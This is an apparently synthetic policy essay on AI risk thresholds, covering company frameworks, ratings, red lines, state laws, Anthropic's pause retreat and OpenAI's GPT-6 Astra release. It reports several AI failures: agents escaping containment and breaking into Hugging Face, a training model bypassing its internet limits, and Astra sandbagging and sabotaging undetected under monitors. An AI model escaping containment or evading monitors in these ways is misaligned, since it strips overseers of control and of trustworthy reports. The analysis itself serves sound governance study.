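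SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as its paper discloses, so it had a conflict of interest in scoring the company, which came third with 24%. G42 got 90% on several criteria, including those for a management risk committee and for outside audits. These scores may reflect favouritism, but a company advised by SaferAI would also naturally have the provisions SaferAI looks for. METR, which had no part in SaferAI's scoring, also found every element on its own checklist in G42's framework. The collaboration helped G42 little on the threshold criteria, where it scored 25% for stating a risk tolerance in words and 0% for stating one with a probability. Leaving G42 out would not change the median of 18%, but it would still have been better for someone else to score it.

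### Whether numbers deserve marks

Even if no company can supply the numbers SaferAI requires, that explains only a small part of the low scores it gives. Five of its 65 criteria specifically require numbers: two on risk tolerance, one on capability thresholds and two on safeguards. Together they make up about 8.6% of the total weight. If Anthropic earned full marks on all five and nothing else changed, its score would rise from 34% to about 42%.

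A more serious problem is that a company can earn these marks while tolerating a very high level of risk. If a company declared that, for every kind of risk, it accepts a 10% chance each year of a million deaths, then judged by the checklists alone it could claim full marks on the three criteria for defining a tolerance, which are worth 7% of the total. It would lose less than 1% for failing to explain why its limit is so much looser than those of other industries. Stelling and colleagues concede that they assess whether a commitment is present, and that a company could therefore score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model.

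xAI provides a real example of numbers and safety coming apart. The July 2025 sheet gave it 75% for numeric capability thresholds, the best mark of the five companies. That same month, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model's tests), despite having promised to share its results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the limits in xAI's draft. The draft's narrow scope may have given xAI an excuse, but its high mark was plainly no guide to how it would behave.

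SaferAI's later ratings are stricter. SaferAI praises the clarity of xAI's two firm limits but scores them only 10% as numeric thresholds, because xAI had not explained why a private test of biology and chemistry questions, or a benchmark of honesty, was a good indicator of a model's risk. The low score is right, since a number deserves credit only if the company can connect it to a harm.

The raters defend numbers mainly as a way for outsiders to check a company's decisions. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a defined tolerance, regulators and the public cannot easily tell whether a release was consistent with the company's own standards. They allow that a framework may also be meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks, and that vague wording may be appropriate for that purpose. But the companies also promised accountability in Seoul, so raters are entitled to hold them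 to that promise.

The companies explain in their frameworks, not in replies to the scores, why they avoid numbers. Microsoft wants flexibility. Meta argues that judging a model by its likely outcomes avoids "over-ascribing risk" to a capability that may never cause harm. Cohere leaves out some risks because it considers the research on their likelihood immature. Stelling and colleagues cite a post on version 3 of Anthropic's policy in which Holden Karnofsky argued that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. Koessler and colleagues had given a similar warning about strict limits.

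These are decent arguments against letting a number decide a release automatically, but much weaker arguments against publishing one. Meta could state how likely an outcome must be before it counts as too risky and still decide each case on the evidence. Cohere's point about immature research applies to estimates of risk, not to how much risk a company will accept.

Supporters of ratings also hope that public grades will improve the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues take this idea partly from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2024 proposal by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, and argue that companies care about their reputation with recruits and regulators. So far, however, companies have been removing numbers from their thresholds. In September 2025, almost a year after SaferAI's first ratings, Google DeepMind dropped a figure from its threshold for AI research.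 The previous version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". xAI removed its remaining limits in June 2026.

Publishing a number gives a company's critics something to attack, which may be why some companies have stopped doing it. A company that said it accepted a 10% yearly chance of a million deaths might gain a few points from SaferAI, but the public reaction would hurt it far more than a low score would. The word "acceptable" could not provoke such a reaction. To argue that a published limit is too high, critics also need some idea of what it should be, and SaferAI's criteria offer only a comparison with other industries.

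## What limits governments and civil society proposed

SaferAI's criteria leave open how high the limits should be, a question governments had promised to help answer. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU planned to develop proposals for shared thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025. The summit passed without any, and governments seem not to have agreed on a threshold since. Researchers and lawmakers have put numbers on how much a model is allowed to help an attacker and on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. But neither the most detailed academic proposal nor the new laws limit the probability of a catastrophe to a specific number.

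### The Paris summit and the OECD survey

Before the AI Action Summit, civil society groups reminded governments of their promise on thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations quoted the ministers' wording in *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. Raman and colleagues describe a January 2025 report in which The Future Society, a non-profit, and its partners asked for the summit to produce a concrete roadmap that developers and evaluators could use.

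The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued in Paris, noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits but proposed no thresholds. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed the declaration, which instead called for open, inclusive and ethical AI and warned against market concentration. The United States did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

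The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the British AI Security Institute ran a session on thresholds at a conference attached to the AI Action Summit, according to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*. People from the nuclear and aviation industries met staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI and the EU's AI Office. In the organizers' summary, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some participants argued that AI is too new and too general for limits like those in aviation. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. The organizers closed with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

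The OECD had also asked a larger group. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts, out of 379 invited, rated 98 statements in September and October 2024. A public consultation with open questions drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. The table shows the experts' average agreement with some of the statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

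| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| A company may not deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
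| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts rejected letting each company set its own threshold, as the Seoul commitments do, more firmly than anything else in the survey. They were much less sure whether thresholds should be quantitative, and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed. They also declined to endorse a strict ban on systems above a risk threshold, mainly because they distrusted the risk estimates. A participant in the consultation wrote of risk thresholds that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

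People who worked for private companies, the sector that writes the thresholds, were roughly neutral (−0.08) on whether capability thresholds should follow from a judgement about acceptable risk, while the other respondents agreed (0.70). They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

The survey is a limited guide to policy. About three fifths of the respondents who gave a country lived in the United States, Britain or France. Nobody asked them whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues admit that the questions may have implied that they are. The answers fit the advice of Koessler and colleagues that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, but Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers, and the way he and his colleagues framed the statements may partly explain the agreement.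 Above all, the experts wanted different risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, but did not propose a figure for any of them.

### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, came closest to supplying what the governments had promised. They published their recommendations in the month of the summit, after a roundtable and a workshop with people from companies, governments, universities and civil society. Their first draft dealt only with malicious use, but they widened the scope because they came to think that the worst harm from AI in critical areas of life could build up slowly. The final version covers eight kinds of risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

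The proposed threshold for socioeconomic disruption is that AI displaces so many jobs, without remedies such as a basic income, that large groups of people cannot subsist. Few would dispute that this outcome is intolerable, but no developer can test a model for it before release, and it depends on welfare policy at least as much as on the model.

Their principles are more useful. Under them, developers should leave a margin of safety by setting the limit where a model's help becomes "substantial", before it becomes severe. If the uncertainty range of a measured effect includes the limit, they should run a larger study before concluding that the model is safe. They should compare a model with what people can do without AI, and not only with rival models, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Some thresholds should ignore safeguards, since users can get around nearly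 all of them. A threshold should also be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict, a requirement that most of the companies' published thresholds would fail.

Raman and colleagues try to meet it themselves with actual values. For CBRN weapons, a model poses an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any stage of an attack:

- It raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
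- It raises the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It takes a novice at least halfway to an expert's performance, provided that the gain is at least 10 points.

With these numbers, evaluators can decide some cases that the companies' wording leaves open. In the invented trial with 100 biology students, five succeeded at the laboratory work without the model and 15 with it. That gain of 10 points is well below 25, so the model passes the first test. However, if experts would have succeeded 25 times in 100, the model has taken the students exactly halfway to expert level, and it fails the third test. The result therefore depends on which test the evaluators use. A developer who wanted to release the model would have a reason to choose the first, although others could still check the result.

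The 25-point limit also applies to the increase in an attack's chance of success, which is quite different from the probability of a catastrophe. In the earlier pathogen example, a gain of only 0.2 points in each group's chance of success added 20 times as much risk as the developer was willing to tolerate. That model would have been well within a 25-point limit on the whole attack.

Applying the limit to each stage helps, but not reliably. A model that tripled the overall odds by raising success at one laboratory step from 12.5% to 37.5% would reach the limit of 25 percentage points, but one that tripled them by raising success at that step from 5% to 15% would not. Raman and colleagues chose 25 points to roughly match a warning level that Anthropic had used for the accuracy of answers, and did not derive it from an acceptable level of risk.

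They also offer a number for deception, with less confidence. Under their main threshold, which is qualitative, no model should be able to deceive its evaluators substantially and persistently about its capabilities or safety. As a proxy, they propose that a model crosses the threshold if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its aims are safe. Guessing would be right half the time. They reason that a model has to recognize a test before it can deliberately do badly on it.

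Such a test would have to be long, because a model that only guesses has about a one in four chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 questions right. A longer test would not help if the model recognizes that it is being tested, a deeper problem that Raman and colleagues point out themselves. Such a model could answer at random and score a reassuring 50%.

### The case for setting limits early

Raman and colleagues ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds now, without waiting for better evidence. Evidence about rare catastrophes is scarce and may come only after one happens, so they want limits that prevent the harm, not just safeguards that respond to it. When in doubt, they say, developers and governments should err on the side of safety.

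They also make a less familiar argument, using misinformation as an example. They suspect people would have found today's level of AI-generated falsehood intolerable ten years ago, but social media has since raised everyone's tolerance. On this view, a society that waits for evidence may judge it by a looser standard than it would have used earlier. A limit set in advance at least records what people thought acceptable before they got used to the technology. The argument seems good, although tolerance can also rise legitimately, when a fear turns out to have been exaggerated.

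One objection to cautious limits is that some harmless models will cross them. Raman and colleagues concede that it might be tolerable for novices to learn about CBRN weapons if they have almost no chance of obtaining the materials. They would set a strict limit anyway, because nobody can estimate that chance reliably. They add that crossing a threshold need not always stop a project and may instead require stronger risk management. This makes their position much easier to accept, since a false alarm that leads to more testing does far less harm than one that keeps a useful product off the market. But it is hard to reconcile with their claim that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. If the thresholds sit well below the point of real danger, some models that cross them will not pose an intolerable risk.

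They think governments should decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers should have to show, with a structured argument backed by evidence, that a model stays within that limit.

### Red lines

In September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Its release was timed for the UN General Assembly. The organizers were CeSIA, a French AI safety centre; The Future Society; and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research group at Berkeley. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

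People use the term "red line" loosely. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit* that the ministers would "set red lines", but a model that exceeded the ministers' thresholds could still be acceptable with good safeguards. Schuett and colleagues reserve "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, though they note that there is no universally accepted definition. In the pathogen example, a capability threshold would let the developer release the model with safeguards that remove 95% of the added risk, while a red line at the same capability would rule the model out even with those safeguards.

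A red line therefore requires less scientific evidence, because nobody has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack or how often a filter will fail. But someone still has to decide whether a model has the forbidden capability. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed the best-known list of red lines. Under it, no AI system should be able to replicate or improve itself without human approval, "unduly" increase its own power, "substantially" help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about any of these abilities. The list makes it no easier than the companies' frameworks do to decide whether a model has crossed a line, because "substantially" is no more precise than Microsoft's "meaningful uplift".

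An incident in July 2026 came close to testing the scientists' line on cyberattacks, which concerns attacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports. The agents clearly acted without anyone directing the attack. Whether they showed the forbidden ability depends on how much harm counts as serious, and on whether breaking into one company proves the ability to cause greater harm elsewhere.

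The 2025 call leaves governments to decide what to prohibit, which probably made it easier for 200 people with different worries to sign. Some possible red lines, such as a ban on AI that impersonates people, are ordinary restrictions on uses of AI that already exist. Governments could apply them without testing a new model's capabilities.

The campaigners treated red lines as compatible with thresholds. They wanted governments to build on the companies' voluntary commitments, enforce them, and hold every advanced developer to "shared thresholds". Raman and colleagues suggest a sensible way to combine the two, which is to set the threshold several steps before the red line. If self-replication is the red line, a developer would have to act while its model is still some way from being able to copy itself.

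### Numbers in the law

Legislators have used numbers more freely than the companies have, but mainly to decide which models and which harms a law covers. The EU's AI Act uses training computation to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, starting at 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues recommend training computation as the first filter.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with whether a model is safe enough to release. Signatories must explain how they will use their risk tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, allow a margin of safety, and proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. They must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, though they may do so in words rather than numbers. The Code is stricter than the Seoul text, but it sets no maximum, and each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

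California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the source of xAI's definition of catastrophe, with its figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The law requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could lead to such an event, and they face civil penalties for breaking their own frameworks. This makes part of the Seoul commitments a legal duty, but it also gives company lawyers a good reason to prefer vague thresholds, which are harder to break.

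The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, much closer to California's.

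| Rule | Severity | Probability | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No number | No number | The company |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" | The company |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" | The company at first, then the courts |
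| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's | The company |

The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion measure severity, but none of these rules sets a figure for probability. The model in the pathogen example adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. An attack that killed thousands would easily meet the severity test in either state, but a developer could argue that one attack in 50 years is not a "material" risk, and a prosecutor could argue that it plainly is.

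They also provide little early warning. In September 2026, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in three states called recent cases of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Such an incident can be alarming without killing anyone or costing anything close to $1 billion.

### The declarations of 2026

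The same incidents brought thresholds back into diplomacy. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the EU issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister initiated. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the signatories. Only nine of the 27 countries that made the Seoul promise signed the call, and neither the United States nor China did.

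The leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and, in CNA's words, "convene states when capability thresholds were crossed". Convening states is a milder response than the ban that a red line implies, but it may be realistic. Governments would find it easier to agree on when to meet than on when to stop a company, and a false alarm would lead to little more than an unnecessary meeting. Somebody would still have to choose the thresholds and establish that a model had crossed one, probably with test results that only the developer holds.

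Seven weeks later, President Macron convened governments and companies for a remote meeting, described in Libnanews's *International security of the AI* (2026), and they adopted a joint declaration on 9 November. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is easy to confuse with the Paris statement of February 2025.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies. Five of the companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) had signed the Seoul commitments. Google, Meta and xAI are not listed. The signatories kept the text open, and the lists vary. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı*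 (2026), a Turkish report on Canada's announcement, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including SaferAI.

The signatories credit the Seoul commitments with helping lay the groundwork for cooperation, but they set no threshold and do not use the word. They promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Comparable results would make it easier to agree on thresholds later. Still, 21 months earlier the governments had hoped to have proposals for thresholds within a common framework, and they are now promising to build that framework.

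Companies also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, which could matter a great deal if an authority adopted a numerical limit. They promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use, but do not say what would oblige them to use these mechanisms, which a threshold would specify. CeSIA, one of the groups behind the red lines campaign, complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

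The declaration came less than eight weeks before the campaign's deadline for an international agreement on red lines. Libnanews reports that Britain plans to put AI at the forefront of G20 discussions when it holds the presidency in 2027, after that deadline.

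## Whether companies stop when a threshold is reached

The strongest promise in the Seoul text is to pause when no safeguards can keep a model's risk below the threshold. The Future of Life Institute says that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. OpenAI delayed parts of the development of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cyberattacks, then released it in September. It also stopped other work for days or weeks at a time in 2026, mostly because of incidents.

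### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models outran its safety procedures. In the first version of its policy, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, Williams and Freund also read the old policy as a commitment to pause.

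Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

What Anthropic recommends for developers differs widely from what it plans to do itself when a model could help expert teams make new biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a model should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security close to the fourth of RAND's security levels. Anthropic itself plans only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on early detection. It could therefore build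 such a model, fall short of what it says safety requires, and continue without breaking its policy.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument about its own, it will wait until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

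The words "highly capable" narrow the promises further. They mean roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic would not have to wait if a model helped experts design a pathogen but sped up AI research by less than this.

Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Any company is free to do so without a policy, so the addition does not restore the obligation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

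Anthropic had made smaller retreats before the rewrite. In October 2024, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. Its reason for the first is respectable, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it had specified, was not dangerous enough to justify automatically stricter safeguards.

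The timing of version 3.0 is harder to interpret. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. But it warned that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. This is discouraging, because AI R&D-4 had seemed one of the easiest thresholds in any framework to observe. Version 3.0 replaced it with the two-years-in-one test and a separate threshold for models with opportunities for sabotage. A company might replace a threshold at such a moment because it has learned that the threshold was badly drawn or because complying with it is about to become burdensome, and both may have been true here.

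### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

At the Paris deadline, OpenAI still had the rule it wrote in December 2023. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) restates that the company could deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. OpenAI therefore had to stop developing any model that remained at "critical" despite its safeguards.

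Two months later, OpenAI replaced the scores. Under the 2025 framework, it must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, even during development. OpenAI judged its own safeguards under both versions, but the old rule at least required it to state, on a four-step scale, how far they had reduced the risk.

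The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These are real restrictions, though the last is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards.

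OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly when this consideration changes the group's judgment.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind made its promises partly conditional on what its competitors did, and Meta qualified its promise on security. In December 2025, both companies' frameworks still contained conditions for a halt.

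In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that all four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledges depend on competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Institute asks Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". Its main recommendations for Meta do not mention pausing.

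Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But readers can check the finding against the documents, and it clearly holds for Anthropic. It is more debatable for OpenAI, whose framework still includes an instruction to halt, though the competitor clause makes the framework weaker than the rule it replaced.

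### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic describes the problem as a collective action problem. Its old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but society cares about the total risk from all of them. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

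The argument works best for misuse. Suppose a rival already offers the model from the earlier pathogen example without safeguards. A second model with the same abilities adds little risk, because attackers can use the first. If the second company pauses, it loses customers and perhaps its influence, and the expected number of attacks hardly changes.

Anthropic's argument is much weaker for models that might act against their developers' wishes. Each such model is a separate source of danger, so one company's decision to stop removes some of the risk even if its rivals continue. The argument also assumes that this decision would not change what rivals do. A leading company that stopped and explained why might persuade governments or competitors that the danger was real. If every leading company adopts Anthropic's reasoning, each will wait for the others to stop.

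As of mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop together on verifiable terms. None of the three companies had offered to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or end it.

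People who follow Anthropic disagree about whether version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The old text warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if other developers did not, and that the company was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied to such defences that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, which made the change "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter post, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke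 its commitments.

The Seoul text allowed Anthropic to change its approach if it explained why, and Anthropic gave a long explanation. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. These reports should give outsiders more to criticize than a threshold alone, but they do not require Anthropic to stop.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its instruction to halt in August 2026, after announcing on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. It paused only the internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

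OpenAI may have followed its framework, since it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical and could argue that the stricter controls were the safeguards it had to specify. But OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, the company was still planning that revision, and on 1 September, it judged Astra by the 2025 definition without mentioning a newer version.

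OpenAI's announcement of 1 September contains the closest thing to a published standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI wrote that they must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorization. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement, so the standard did little to constrain the company.

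OpenAI reported that, in its tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a user who could make 20 independent attempts would still have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also uses other protections, including filters outside the model and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the actual risk should be lower, but OpenAI did not say by how much.

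Astra also did better on unauthorized behaviour. In tests designed to draw a model into attacking the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

But Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

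Astra's evasion of monitors in testing matters because monitoring is one of the safeguards the release depends on. Under the 2025 framework, if OpenAI finds that a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold up despite this ability. OpenAI answers that Astra evaded the monitors largely when testers told it to, and that in other tests it respected restrictions better than its predecessor. This is reasonable, but it relies on tests of a model that can hide its abilities from testers.

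OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work.

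### Whether the release kept the Seoul promise

OpenAI's release is consistent with the phrase "unless adequately mitigated", because the Seoul text leaves the assessment of residual risk to the company, and OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough.

OpenAI's framework gives outsiders little help in judging whether the mitigations were adequate. Safeguards cannot bring a model back below a capability threshold, so OpenAI can only say that it has "sufficiently" minimized the risk, and it has published no figure for what is sufficient.

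Under the December 2023 rule, OpenAI could have released Astra only by claiming that safeguards had lowered the risk two levels, from "critical" to "medium". It might well have done so, but critics would have had a more definite claim to dispute.

OpenAI also made the decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the group. This would help if commercial pressure is the main worry, though the group is made up of OpenAI's own staff.

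### What caused OpenAI's halts

OpenAI halted or held back work several times in August and September 2026. The table sorts the main cases by cause.

| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | From 7 August, until each activity complied | Threshold |
| Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Incident, with the threshold as a second reason |
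| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Incident and threshold |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, after 20 September | Incident |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced in September | Failed internal standard |

The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the breach of Hugging Face in July and the early signs that Astra might be Critical as the two reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI linked the pause specifically to the breach and the need to secure its training systems. The largest run stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards and gathered evidence that its models behaved as intended.

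In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because a model in training had got round the limits on its internet access. This account comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's safety statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The threshold led OpenAI to warn the public before it was certain of Astra's abilities, and to extend its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI might have done some of this anyway after the breach, which came within weeks of the threshold being reached. The only halt that the threshold clearly caused by itself was limited to one model, and work that met the new controls continued, whereas the incidents stopped work across several models.

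OpenAI also got no warning of the July breach from the threshold. The breach did not involve Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, so it came from a model the company had not placed at that level. OpenAI admits its monitoring at the time did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. It concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

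The rules that OpenAI introduced after the breach are more precise than its published thresholds. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. IT之家 reported that by November the company could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This kind of rule depends on what a model is doing, so nobody has to decide in advance which abilities would be intolerable. But it may come too late, since the model must already have done something alarming.

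Anthropic's experience in 2026 also suggests that companies can be cautious without a threshold, and that a government can stop them even if a threshold doesn't. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Yet the Future of Life Institute cites Anthropic's Mythos system, which found thousands of unknown software flaws, as an example of a model too consequential to release without strong restrictions. In June, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

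OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the halt that most resembles the Seoul pause commitment. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Under OpenAI's framework, staff choose a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard in each deployment, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have missed one of these minimums. If so, OpenAI kept the spirit of its promise by applying a safeguard threshold it had not published.

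## What the mix of words and numbers shows about the science

It is tempting to read the state of AI risk science off the companies' thresholds. The argument usually runs like this:

1. If anyone could estimate the risk of a catastrophe from AI, companies would state the probability they accept.
2. No company states one.
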